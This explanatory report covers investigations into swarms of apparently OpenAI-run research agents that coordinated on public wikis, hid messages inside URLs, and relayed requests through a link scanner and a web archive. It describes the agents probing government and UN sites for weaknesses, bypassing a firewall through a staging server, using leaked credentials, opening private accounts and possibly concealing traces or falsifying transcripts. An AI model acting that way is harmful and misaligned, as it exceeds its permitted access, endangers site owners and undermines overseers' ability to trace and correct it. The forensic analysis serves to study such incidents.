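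| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide | At least 10 | Sites where he found information that the agents had left |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity, most of them not traced to a company |
| A later public explorer of the agents' edits | 30 | Sites with 7,203 edits between them |

Yoon's count of 18 sites and the Von Arx group's count of 23 exclude DseWiki, because both included only sites that nobody had reported before. Tom's Hardware wrote that researchers had identified between 18 and 23 potentially affected sites, but the two counts come from separate lists. Together, the lists contain between 23 different sites, if all of Yoon's are on the other list, and 41, if none are. The total is probably well inside that range, since most investigators found the same core sites.

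The explorer has 7,203 edits, far fewer than the roughly 17,000 on DseWiki alone, so it must leave out most or all of DseWiki's. If it leaves out the whole wiki, adding it back gives 31 sites and about 24,000 edits. The explorer's edits average about 240 per site, but a few sites probably account for most of them, since Axios describes most finds as a handful of posts.

It is also unclear what should count as one site. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, which one investigator might count as six sites and another as one host. It is similarly unclear how to count Vanderbilt's link shortener and a statistics page on which DeGraff found agent activity. A difference of five or ten between two counts could therefore come entirely from how the investigators defined a site.

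### Why small sites are hard to cover

An investigator would ideally confirm a find by comparing the public post with the site's access log, but the owners of many of these sites are hard to reach. Reuters wrote to the people behind a chemistry wiki, two Polish technology workers' personal websites, some wikis about puzzle games and a 20-year-old hobby site about text-editing software, and none of them replied. Reuters also could not reach DseWiki's operator. It did reach Leitner, who said OpenAI had not contacted him.

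A Massachusetts high-school teacher set up the chemistry wiki in 2008 for students in an advanced course. Agents made nearly 30 edits there between May and July, leaving links to help one another with their tasks. An absent owner could easily miss edits that came about once every three days, or mistake them for ordinary spam. The Swarmchasers' list includes this wiki, but searching only for sudden bursts of activity would probably have missed it.

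Surviving records also differ by type of site. DseWiki and Fractal keep the text of all but the shortest edits. Vanderbilt's link shortener publicly shows each link's target and creation time, but these don't identify who made the link. An investigator therefore has to work out separately what each service recorded and how to search it. Ordinary search engines can only partly replace this work, because they don't crawl every small site and often skip old versions of wiki pages, which is where an agent's message will be if a moderator has removed it from the current version.

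According to Nolan, DeGraff found that agents had requested a single Vanderbilt campus news address tens of thousands of times. Their requests contained queries for FBI crime data, which the university's public statistics page displayed in a log that anyone could read. A commenter under *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* had described the general case, in which a server publishes its own access log, so reading one of its pages changes another.

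The agents may only have been trying to get the crime data, without meaning to leave messages in the public log. If so, Vanderbilt's statistics page would still count as a place where agents left traces, but it could reasonably be left out of a count of places where they communicated.

The log also exposed one person's access key for the FBI's crime-statistics site. DeGraff found that agents had searched the web for keys that people had carelessly left in public, then used them to download data. The data was public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. But an investigator who starts from the FBI's records could trace the queries to the wrong person, because those records presumably link each query to whoever registered the key. The Vanderbilt log would reveal the mistake, but only to an investigator who knew to check a university's statistics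 page.

### Messages held inside web addresses

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, found about 1,000 messages that no website had stored. The lab's *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* explains that the agents used public services that can turn the text in a web address into a page. An agent encoded its message as part of an address. When another agent opened the address, the service decoded the message and sent it to that agent. The service did not need to keep a copy because the address contained the whole message.

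The wiki data mentioned one of these services, so Zenity's researchers looked for surviving copies of the addresses and found some in backlink indexes, which are databases of links between web pages. The indexes had recorded the addresses as links, and the researchers could decode each one to recover its message. They then searched the indexes for other addresses containing data sources or intermediary services the agents had used. They found messages on four services, mostly with index dates between 10 May and 20 July.

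The messages look more like a shared notebook than a conversation. Many contain one link and a label, and others list several routes to the same data, perhaps because a route that failed for one agent might work for another. Fewer contain the answers themselves. A text search for "Iowa" would not find an encoded message about Iowa, so volunteers who relied on name and phrase searches could easily have missed all the encoded messages.

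Zenity Labs has good evidence linking most of the messages, but not all, to the DseWiki agents. Most contain destinations and identifiers that also appear in the wiki data, and some use the same intermediary services. About a third concern subjects that the original report does not mention, such as a private school in Srinagar and a South African cycle race. Zenity Labs connects these to the others by technique and type of question, but says the link is unconfirmed. A few dozen more are bare tests that contain nothing to identify their source. The number of messages that specifically match the wiki data is therefore probably closer to 600 than 1,000.

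Zenity also points out that a backlink index normally picks up an address from a page that links to it, and nobody has found the linking pages. Zenity suspects that they are on undiscovered message boards, which seems plausible. An encoded message would usually be long enough for DseWiki's edit history to keep, so the missing pages are more likely to be on sites with poorer records or sites that have since disappeared.

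If no index recorded an address, outsiders have almost no way to recover the message. The service that decoded it may have logged the request, and the developer's transcripts should show the agent composing or opening the address, but neither is public. Zenity's data also give little idea of how many messages there were in total, because nobody knows what share of the linking pages the indexes visited. The agents wrote about 2,000 messages if the indexes recorded half of them, and about 50,000 if the indexes recorded one in fifty.

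Zenity's method could find a chain of services only if the chain began with an address that contained encoded text, so it also missed any activity in which agents used the same intermediaries without this first step.

### Fake posts and later activity

Fake agent posts appeared after the researchers published their report. They were easy to make because anyone could download the real messages and copy a name, a rare string or a question about Iowa onto an old wiki. A matching string would have been strong evidence in August, but it is now weak evidence if nobody can date the post.

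To rule out a fake made after publication, an investigator needs a date that the writer of the post did not supply. A wiki's edit history can provide one, as can a link shortener's record of when someone created a link. The Vanderbilt links from 18 June are more than eleven weeks older than the report, so nobody could have copied them from it. Dates in usernames don't help, because they were random. A site's owner could alter its records, so an independent copy is better evidence. For example, an outside index had recorded Zenity's messages by July.

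Real agents could contaminate the search too. An agent with web access might read about DseWiki and try the same thing, or a later model might learn the agents' names during training. A commenter under *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* said that the researchers' website rejects requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. This would reduce the risk, but the researchers do not control the many news articles and copies of the data.

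In October the Swarmchasers looked for agents that were still active. According to *Rogue AI's Day at the Zoo* (2026), in the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, they hid an email address on web pages in white text, which people would not notice but an agent would read, and offered to answer questions. They had ten emails in Mandarin by the next morning, and eventually 33. The senders wanted help with questions about Alibaba's maps service. Many called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's model, and the volunteers traced them to servers owned by the Chinese technology company Tencent.

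The bait solved the dating problem, because each email arrived after the volunteers had set it, but it did not show who was responsible. Tencent rents servers to other companies, so the senders could have belonged to Tencent or to one of its customers. Fat Tail Daily takes the name Claude as a sign that the model was Chinese and had been trained on Claude's answers, but the agents could also have been running Claude itself. Either way, these agents had a different task from the ones on DseWiki, so the emails should not be counted as part of the earlier swarm's activity. The volunteers later said that misleading the agents had been a bad idea.

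### Estimating the number of unfound sites

In *The Great Escape*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) describes the swarm activity as "fully traceable through public records". This may be roughly true of the activity people have found, but it can't be true of messages that left no public record. Von Arx was much more cautious in September, telling Satter and Seetharaman, "We have no idea how much is out there."

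Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more and check how many have marks. If a third of the second catch is marked, then the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish in the lake. This is called capture-recapture, and the formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of animals in both.

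Two lists of websites can replace the two catches. Yoon listed 18 sites and Von Arx's group listed 23. Reuters published these totals but not the full lists, so the overlaps below are invented.

| Invented overlap | Different sites on the two lists | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 18 × 23 / 12 ≈ 35 | About 6 |
| 16 | 25 | 18 × 23 / 16 ≈ 26 | About 1 |

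Von Arx's group found 12 of the sites on Yoon's list, or two-thirds of them. If it also found two-thirds of all the sites that exist, its 23 sites imply a total of about 35. A larger overlap between the lists would imply a smaller total and make the search look more complete. An overlap of 16 would give an estimate of about 26. The later explorer already has 30 sites, which suggests that 26 is too low, provided that the explorer counts sites in the same way.

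The method works only if being on one list does not make a site more likely to be on the other. The two searches almost certainly fail this condition, because both started from the same German wiki and investigators were posting their finds publicly within hours. If there were really 60 sites, two independent searches of this size would share about seven on average. If shared leads raised the overlap to 14, the formula would give about 30, half the true number.

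The problem could be even worse here, because Von Arx told Reuters that her group had "tallied up credible finds". If that tally included sites that other people had found, all 18 of Yoon's might be on it. The overlap would then be 18, and the formula would give a total of 23, the length of the longer list.

Even if the two groups had never communicated, both would have tended to find the easy sites. Suppose 30 sites are easy to find because they have a public edit history full of obvious names, and 60 are hard to find because they have hardly any searchable text. Yoon finds half of the easy sites and 5% of the hard ones, which gives him his 18. Von Arx's group finds two-thirds of the easy sites and 5% of the hard ones, which gives it 23. On average, they would share about ten sites, nearly all of them easy. The formula would then give a total of about 41, when the true number is 90.

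Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If three of the 23 sites contained only fakes or ordinary spam, and none of the three was on Yoon's list, removing them would reduce the estimate from about 35 to 30. Different definitions of a site can also raise it, because if one list names a host and the other names a wiki on that host, a real match may go unnoticed. These errors are probably smaller than the effects of shared leads and uneven visibility, so the formula is more likely to underestimate the total than overestimate it.

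Comparing the real lists would still show how much the searches overlapped and which kinds of site only one group had found. A better test would be to give a new team the agents' names and strings, but not the list of known sites, and have it search in a different way. If the team found mostly sites already on the list, the public part of the record would probably be close to complete.

But adding more teams could not correct for sites that left no public record, because those sites cannot appear on any list. OpenAI could count them more directly by searching its transcripts for every address its agents sent information to. It told Reuters that it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. It did not directly answer questions about how many sites its agents had used.

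## Requests sent through a link scanner and a web archive

Searches of old wikis mostly turn up places where an agent wrote something, because an agent that only reads a page normally leaves no public trace. But in 2026, some agents fetched pages through relays that publish much of what they fetch. Investigators could use these records to follow agents that had never posted a message, though the records omit the sender's address, which had been very useful on DseWiki.

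Investigators have looked closely at two such relays. One is urlquery.net, a free scanner for suspicious links. When a user submits a web address, the scanner opens it in an isolated browser and publishes a report of what it found. The other is Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that gives researchers access to files saved since 1996. According to Pplware's *Arquivo.pt tem um papel importante na IA em português de Portugal*, the archive collects the Portuguese web every three months and about 400 fast-changing sites every day. Its ArchivePageNow feature also lets anyone save a page immediately, even one unrelated to Portugal.

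If an agent asked a scanner like this to open the invented hospital-bed file, with "heron-4417" at the end of the file's address, the request could leave three records.

| Invented record | Time | Source address | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner's private log, if it keeps one | 09:41:05 | 203.0.113.24, the agent's egress address | The web address to open, and the user's account if there is one |
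| Scanner's public report | 09:41:07 | None | The full web address, including "heron-4417", and what came back |
| Target's access log | 09:41:07 | 198.51.100.7, the scanner's own address | The same path, with the name of the scanner's browser |

The target's log and the public report both contain "heron-4417", so an investigator can easily match them. The match gives no new information about the sender, though, and only the scanner's private log has the agent's address.

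Neither urlquery.net nor Arquivo.pt appears to have said publicly whether it keeps the IP addresses of people who submit pages, or for how long. Pplware reports that Arquivo.pt is worried about large-scale automated use only because of the load on its equipment. The investigators therefore had to use the content and timing of the requests to work out who sent them.

The timing, at least, is reliable, because Arquivo.pt includes the capture time, to the second, in the address of each saved copy. A request dated June therefore cannot have been faked after the wiki posts became public.

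### The scans on urlquery.net

On 23 September, researchers from Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, and several other organisations released about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that they thought agents might have requested. Anyone can ask urlquery.net for a scan, so the researchers had to recognise agents by their requests. Cable and colleagues rely mainly on the kind of data the sender wanted, how the sender escalated after each failure, and an unusual technique of packing a small program into a web address.

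These are sensible signs to look for, because people normally use a link scanner to check whether an email is a fraud, and hardly anyone would use one to look up government statistics. But to the extent that scans were chosen because they requested data the wiki agents had also looked for, finding the same data sources throughout the set is a result of the selection and can't count as evidence of a common operator. Choosing scans by their content would also tend to miss any agent that used the scanner in an ordinary way.

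The earliest case in which the researchers have much confidence is from 6 March. The requester first tried to fetch Thai drug-enforcement statistics directly. When that failed, the requester tried a service that converts web pages into text, and then packed a program into a web address for the link scanner to run. This looks a lot like an agent working on a task. A person could have done the same, but it would have been a surprising amount of effort for one table.

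From mid-April, the same technique appears in thousands of requests, many of them for the data sources that the DseWiki agents used. These requests collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki, which is probably the study's best evidence that one organisation was behind both. If the two were unrelated, and the scans could have ended on any day in a three-month period, the chance of their ending on that day would have been about 1%. The scanner might have blocked the agents, but that would not explain why they also stopped editing a German wiki.

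In November 2025, somebody sent bursts of requests for historical theme park statistics and Thai government data. These requests were cruder than the later ones, and Cable and colleagues say they are less confident that the same agents made them. They include the November requests because these look like attempts to complete a task and because later agents went to the same sources. Both reasons would also apply if another company's agents, or a student running a simple script, had made the requests.

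Similar activity appeared as late as 16 September. The wiki agents' posts had been public for 12 days by then, so another operator's agents might have copied the technique from them.

The requests became more inventive between November and June, so the researchers suggest that the agents may have learned to use the scanner over one or more training runs. They say the evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. The same progression could occur if a developer replaced one model with a better one, or if somebody else sent the November requests.

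#### Three sets of failed probes

In May and June, agents using the scanner also probed three data providers for security weaknesses after failing to get data in the ordinary way. On 25 and 26 May, they were looking for a photograph in the University of New Mexico's digital library, and on 28 May for education figures from Data USA, a site that republishes US government data. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports seven probes of the library and twelve of Data USA. The researchers found no sign that any of them worked.

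On 20 and 21 June, agents tried to download a file of pharmaceutical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), a firewall blocked their requests and probes, and the agents then fetched the file from a server the institute uses for testing. They bypassed the site's bot protection, but the file was public.

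Cable and colleagues directly tied the Data USA and Australian cases to the DseWiki swarm because of shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not tie the New Mexico case to it, although its dates also fall within the period of the wiki activity. Timing alone is not enough to link cases, and shared tactics are better evidence of which model was used than of who operated it. Shared targets are probably the best evidence of the three, if the targets are obscure.

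On the day the researchers published, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several Australian government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The researchers thought the announcement probably covered the incident they had found, which gave them a partial check on their attribution. They had no similar check for Data USA, so that attribution still depends mainly on resemblance.

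The scans are also an incomplete record of how the agents used the scanner. On 14 June, agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account, which would have let them keep their scans private. A successful probe could therefore be missing from the public reports.

### A benchmark question and 200,000 requests

A week later, on 30 September, the Transluce researchers published a follow-up that also used records from Arquivo.pt. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site with civil-rights data about schools. One of the requests was a failed probe. In the 40 seconds before it, the archive recorded nine requests with odd or impossible values in the state field. Cable and colleagues say the purpose of these requests is unclear without the agents' reasoning.

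The first six of the nine came about two seconds apart. At that pace, one agent sending one request at a time would need more than four and a half days to send 200,000. Either several agents were at work or someone's program was sending many requests at once, and the archive's public copies don't show which.

More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI that also appears in many of the names on DseWiki. The tag alone is weak evidence of a connection to OpenAI, because "oai" also stands for the Open Archives Initiative, whose technical standard many libraries use.

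The rest of the tag is more useful. In the researchers' example, the digits after "oai" begin with 1781683408. Read as a Unix timestamp, which counts seconds since the start of 1970, this is 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June. The archive saved the page 17 seconds later, at 08:03:45. So a program probably generated the tag when it sent the request, perhaps to make each address unique and force the archive to fetch a fresh copy. If OpenAI's agents sent the requests, OpenAI should be able to find the tag's full number in a transcript, or at least find the code that produced it.

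#### What the match identifies

The requests resemble an attempt to answer one question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of questions Google made to test how well AI models find obscure information online. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to pupils reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying in the 2017–2018 school year. Visitors to the Department's site request a figure by entering codes for the year, measure and state. The researchers found requests with the codes for that school year, victims of race-based bullying and the four states.

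A coincidence is very unlikely. There are 230,300 ways to choose four states out of 50. People are more likely to compare neighbouring states than random ones, but they would also have to choose the same year and the same narrow measure.

Cable and colleagues report that 99.6% of the tagged requests use a combination of these three fields, and conclude that the senders were trying to answer the DeepSearchQA question. The percentage may overstate how closely the requests match that question. The tagged request they give as an example is for a different year, a state that is not among the four, and a measure other than race-based bullying. Its sender may well have been searching for the right codes, because the researchers say that agents often tried numbers in order until they found the one they needed. But if 99.6% is the share of requests that filled in the three fields with any values,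 someone looking for a completely different figure on the same site could produce the same percentage. The requests with the exact codes are better evidence that the senders were working on the DeepSearchQA question.

Even a perfect match would not identify the operator, because anyone can download DeepSearchQA. OpenAI, Google, a university or a company that ranks AI models might use it to train or test models. If, for example, 40 organisations were running agents on the benchmark in June, the match would show that the sender was probably one of them, but not which one. If the question had instead come from a private set held only by a developer and two of its suppliers, the same match would have narrowed the likely senders to three. The unpublished questions on DseWiki were therefore better evidence about the operator than a question from a public benchmark.

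Veja's *Agentes de IA tentam invadir sites dos governos dos EUA e Canadá* reported that the evidence pointed to technology from both Google and OpenAI. The only connection with Google in the article is that Google made the benchmark, which doesn't show that the agents used Google's technology.

Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a page that lists the lab's reports and posts by volunteers, includes a later case, posted on 4 October, in which agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One agent split its code across 42 web addresses. The volunteers matched the work to a question in Humanity's Last Exam, another public benchmark, but list both the model and the operator as unknown. A post of 14 October describes searches of five historical newspaper archives through urlquery.net, again with model and operator unknown. Another post from the same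 day connects benchmark runs to models from other developers.

The case that OpenAI was the source of the Department of Education requests therefore depends on the tags, the use of a relay and the date, one day after activity on DseWiki jumped. The volume of 200,000 requests in a day may add a little support, because it suggests training. A developer training a model may have it attempt the same question many times, while an organisation that only wants a benchmark score usually asks each question once or a few times. However, a single badly written program could also have produced a large share of the requests.

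#### The Canadian requests

The archive also recorded 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The sender was searching for records of divorces in Canada between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests were probes, all of which apparently failed. Veja quotes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security as saying it had no indication that government systems had been compromised.

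Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI. They note that the sender used the same archive at about the same time as the agents they do attribute to OpenAI, aggressively collected obscure information, and looked for weaknesses when it met obstacles. Any capable agent with the same kind of task and the same restrictions might do these things. The researchers cite no tag or matching wiki page that would tie the requests to a particular company.

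Their caution seems right, even though OpenAI may still be the most likely source. By the end of September, investigators had found many OpenAI agents using relays, which made OpenAI a natural suspect in any new case. They had found those agents partly because they were looking for the names and strings from DseWiki. Agents from a company whose posts nobody had published would have been much harder to recognise, so OpenAI's share of the known cases may be larger than its share of the actual traffic.

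### The scans of UNCTADstat

Transluce's first set of scans included many requests to UNCTADstat, the statistics site of the UN Conference on Trade and Development, but the study did not examine them in detail. Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, did so a few days later. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) reports more than 16,500 scans between 13 April and 19 June, or about 240 a day. If all of them are in Transluce's set, more than half of that set concerns a single website, so a large number of scans does not imply a large number of targets.

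The agents were looking for figures on food trade, tradable industries and countries' productive capacities. They seem to have been able only to fetch pages, while part of the UN site responded only when a visitor submitted a form. The scanner runs the code in any page it opens, so agents gave it pages containing code that submitted the form, then read the result in the scanner's report. They first got data this way on 21 April, for Norway, Iceland and Denmark, and over the following weeks they found ways to get more data from each scan.

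Sometimes the agents put another relay between the scanner and the UN site. An investigator starting from UNCTAD's log would then need the logs of both the relay and the scanner to trace a request back to the agent.

#### How the scans led to OpenAI

Rowan H-J had neither of those logs, but used the wikis instead. On 6 June, agents scanned UNCTADstat's data on trade in plastics at 21:06 and 22:40 UTC. At 23:20, a user called "PublicDataResearchAgentT93214" created a page on Fractal, one of the wikis that the DseWiki agents also used. The page listed the exact addresses from those scans.

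Unlike the scanner, the wikis recorded their visitors' addresses. Visitors from 54 Azure addresses had created this page or made other edits and searches about UNCTAD, and the swarm had also edited DseWiki from 45 of those addresses. Azure has a huge number of addresses, so two unrelated customers would rarely share so many. The overlap would be weaker evidence of a connection if some of the UNCTAD edits were themselves on DseWiki, because their addresses would match automatically.

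The argument has three steps: whoever scanned the UN site was connected with whoever wrote the page on Fractal, the writers on Fractal belonged to the DseWiki swarm, and OpenAI has admitted that the swarm was its own. The last two steps are strong. The first is a little weaker because the scanner's reports are public, so someone else could have copied the addresses from them. But it is hard to imagine a stranger noticing two scans about plastics and posting them on an obscure wiki within 40 minutes. Another agent from the same swarm could easily have done this, but then the evidence would still point to OpenAI.

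The scans also contained labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" and "OAI_META_1312", which add about as much evidence as the usernames on DseWiki did. Based on all the evidence, Rowan H-J calls it "highly likely" that OpenAI's agents did the scanning.

The evidence for that judgement is stronger for June than for April. The Fractal page concerns scans from a single evening, and the labels in his timeline start in the middle of May. The DseWiki agents did not try to edit any public wiki until 11 May, so the first four weeks of scans have no wiki activity to match. The only evidence linking those scans to the later ones is that both were used to seek similar data from the same site, with steadily improving versions of the same methods. A single operator is the simplest explanation, but the evidence is indirect.

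He did not have the questions the agents were trying to answer, and could only guess at them from the data they requested. He thought the questions came from an internal set that OpenAI uses for training or evaluation, but could not tell which of the two it was. He also did not know whether they had the same format as the questions on DseWiki, belonged to the same set, or went to the same agents. He did not know why the agents had avoided contacting the UN site directly. Their operator might have prevented it, or the site might have blocked their addresses.

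### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has answered some of these findings, usually through the press.

| Target | How the researchers attributed the activity | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Directly to the DseWiki swarm | Acknowledged its part in a group of Australian incidents that probably includes this one |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Part of a wider pattern, some of which they could not attribute | Confirmed that its agents visited two sites, and said they saw only public information |
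| US Department of Commerce | Part of the same pattern | Confirmed, and said that the data was public |
| US Department of Education | To an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI | Still investigating in late September |
| UNCTADstat | "Highly likely" to OpenAI's agents | Reviewing the findings |

The answers about the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Commerce and the Department of Education come from a statement to *The New York Times*, summarised in Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026). Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* adds that agents used developer credentials they had found online to reach data from the Census Bureau, part of the Department of Commerce. The Department of Education said its reviews had found no impact on its website or databases.

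OpenAI said of the UNCTADstat traffic that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reads this as implying some form of ownership. That is plausible, since a company has little reason to brief the UN about somebody else's agents, but OpenAI might also have offered the briefing because newspapers had connected its name with the traffic. Its reply is much less than the admission it made about DseWiki.

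None of these answers includes information from the relays. If OpenAI found the tags from the Department of Education requests in its transcripts, that would settle who sent those requests. Finding nothing would be harder to interpret, because the requests might have come from another company, from a customer whose software added the tags without the model producing them, or from runs whose transcripts OpenAI had not kept. A submitter's IP address from Arquivo.pt could help distinguish these possibilities, particularly if it belonged to a block registered to OpenAI or another developer.

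According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*, OpenAI told TechCrunch that some of the activity overlapped with cases it had already investigated. The company said it was still prioritizing the most serious incidents but had begun extending its review to lower-risk cases, such as agents sending too many queries to a site, and expected the work to take months.

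## Deleted, private and expiring records

From 14 June, some agents opened accounts with the link scanner, which let them keep their scans out of its public reports. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, found this gap and two similar ones when it reviewed the agents' public traces in late September. Its investigators, Majid and colleagues, concluded that they could not rule out access to sensitive data from public information alone. Some newspapers wrote that the agents had covered their tracks, which the firm had not established.

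### A weekend with the public records

The firm began its review after reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked websites of the Australian government and the US Department of Education. It spent 48 hours examining public data from March to 20 September, including scan reports, archived requests and posts from the German wiki. It published initial findings on 28 September and a much more detailed post on 1 October. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the first post named 55 targeted websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic, the International Energy Agency and the US public health agency, the CDC.

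The total of 55 sites does not distinguish downloading a public table from asking for a hidden file, so it cannot be read as 55 break-ins. Smalley writes that the agents accessed data from all 55 sites, while The Indian Express (2026) writes that they probed them. On Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, the firm found requests from 19 June for configuration files and a backup copy of a script, but no evidence that any succeeded. It also re-examined the probe of the Department of Education that Cable and colleagues had reported, and again could confirm only an attempt.

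The firm found that agents had got into several staging environments, which are copies of a website used to test changes before release. These belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Data USA, the UN's trade statistics site and IHME, a health research institute. Some of the requests to the Australian test server returned data. As far as the firm knew, all of it was already public, but test servers can also hold unreleased figures, so this kind of access could expose sensitive data.

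The investigators started from activity that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Their evidence for the connection is strongest for the Australian institute. On 21 June a user called "ResearchHelperY" created a page on DseWiki asking for exact prescription figures for parts of Victoria and ways to retrieve them. Agents were using the link scanner to get the institute's prescription data on 20 and 21 June, and OpenAI has admitted running the wiki agents and playing a part in the Australian incidents. For a site like Climate Reanalyzer, the link depends much more on the use of the same relay in the same week. The detailed post links to individual scans and archived requests, so readers can check that somebody sent them, but it is harder to check that the sender was OpenAI. Smalley noted on 1 October that the firm had given little detail about how it reached its conclusions, and that no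 outside expert had confirmed them.

The total of 55 could also be too low. According to The Indian Express, the firm saw a spike in activity against Australian targets between 16 and 21 June. Within days, the agents went through tools and tactics that human groups would take months or years to develop. The firm found the activity harder to recognise and group because the agents' methods varied so much, and an investigator who searches for one technique will miss the agents that didn't use it.

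### What disappeared, and who may still have it

#### Expiring messages

Some agents sent their results through a push-notification service, which passes short messages to anyone who subscribes to a channel. The Indian Express explains that the agents may have done this because their own tools could not download the data directly, and that the service deletes messages after 12 hours by default. The link scanner records which addresses a page contacts, so outsiders may still be able to see that a page sent something to the service, but they can't read the message on the service after it expires.

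The newspaper concludes that no one knows what the data was. This is probably true of outsiders, but OpenAI's transcripts should contain a copy if the company kept them, because an agent had to read a message to use it. The target site's access log should also show which file the site sent and how large the response was. In the invented example of the hospital-bed file, a response of 48,213 bytes, the exact size of the public file, would suggest that the agent got the public file and nothing else. A response of several megabytes from a page that the site had never published would need explaining.

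Outsiders can occasionally recompute a result. One scan report preserved the program that an agent had used on the Australian test server. The program opened a workbook of monthly prescription figures, selected certain rows and averaged twelve values in each. The workbook is public, so anyone could repeat the calculation even if every copy of the answer had vanished. This would not work for a file that only the agent could reach.

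#### Private accounts

When an agent scanned a page from a private account, the public could not see any of the report, including the address the agent requested and any response. The scanner's operator probably still had the report, along with the email address used to open the account. The target's log would also contain the visit, because the scanner's browser has to contact the target whether or not the report is public.

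A site owner could use this to estimate how many scans are missing from the public reports. Suppose a site logged 60 visits from the scanner on 20 June, and the public reports account for 45 of them. The other 15 were presumably private. An ordinary customer of the scanner might have run some of them, so the owner would need to check what those scans requested or ask the scanner's operator which accounts ran them.

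Public scan requests for the wiki agents' data sources collapsed on the day the agents stopped editing DseWiki. Together, these changes suggest that somebody stopped the agents, but some could have kept scanning from private accounts, and those scans would not appear in the public reports.

#### Temporary mailboxes

The agents used disposable email services to get the addresses they needed to open accounts. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, one inbox was set to delete itself after 48 hours. Majid and colleagues say that such mailboxes could receive registration and verification emails. If they received nothing else, deleting them mainly removes the link between an agent and its account. But Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that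 the agents created the mailboxes and accounts to download data, so some results may also have been lost.

The scanner's operator should still know which address opened each account, and the mailbox provider may have a log of who read the inbox. Smalley writes that the agents created the mailboxes through the scanner. This might explain how outsiders know about an inbox that no longer exists, since the scanner would have recorded the page where an agent set it up.

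These gaps are less serious than some accounts suggest. In the examples above, a service deleted its own data on a timer or an account kept it private, so the targets' access logs should be intact unless their owners have since discarded them. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* says instead that the agents deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. Deleting a target's access log would normally require control of its server, and would destroy the best evidence of what the agents took.

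### Concealment or a side effect

The agents may have chosen these services to hide. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of the firm, told the *Financial Times* that this was possible and that such behaviour is more typical of human hackers. Or the gaps may be a side effect of the limits on the agents. They had to find a service that would fetch a page and return the result in a form they could read, and free services of this kind often delete data quickly because storage costs money. The firm said it could not tell which explanation was right.

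Several kinds of evidence would help to separate them.

| Evidence | Would suggest concealment | Would suggest a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning before it used the service | It wanted to avoid being noticed or blocked | It needed a feature, or a way to get its result back |
| Expiry time | The agent shortened it, or deleted messages early | The agent left the default in place |
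| Alternatives | A public service was working, and the agent switched to a private one | The public service had failed or lacked something the agent needed |
| Other behaviour at the time | The agent also stopped signing its posts or sharing its methods | The agent went on working openly elsewhere |

The public record only partly covers the last three rows. The 12-hour limit is a default, so it is weak evidence of concealment. The 48-hour limit on the mailbox would be stronger evidence if the agent picked it from a list that included longer periods, but it could equally have been the provider's standard setting. The private accounts are the most suspicious of the three, although an agent could have wanted them for the extra scanner features they unlocked.

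The agents' behaviour on DseWiki is a good reason to doubt that the swarm as a whole was hiding. A week after the first private accounts, "ResearchHelperY" was still asking for help on a page that anyone could read, and about half of the agents' usernames pointed to OpenAI. Some agents may still have been hiding. An agent might also have let the public see its work while trying to keep the scanner's operator from noticing and blocking it.

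However, The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests. Concealment is therefore a realistic possibility here, but the tests are only indirect evidence about why an agent opened an account with a link scanner in June.

The agents' reasoning would be the best evidence, and Zainab Ali Majid, another co-founder, pointed out that OpenAI has the main access to it. It might not be conclusive, because an agent can act for a reason it doesn't write down, and Redwood Research found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. Besides transcripts, the firm asked for records of the agents' tool calls, the targets' internal logs and whatever the relays and other services had kept.

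OpenAI replied that most of what it had looked at so far was "routine research tasks", in which agents read public pages to answer a question, and that its models often use government websites because they are authoritative. This fits the firm's findings, since Majid and colleagues also think that the agents began with ordinary research. But OpenAI said little about the agents' methods, and an agent can try to break into a server to finish a routine task. The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of requests, so there could be many exceptions even if most of the activity was routine.

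### Finding nothing in an incomplete record

An investigation can find no access to sensitive data even if some occurred. The more likely the search was to detect such access, the more strongly a finding of no access suggests that none occurred.

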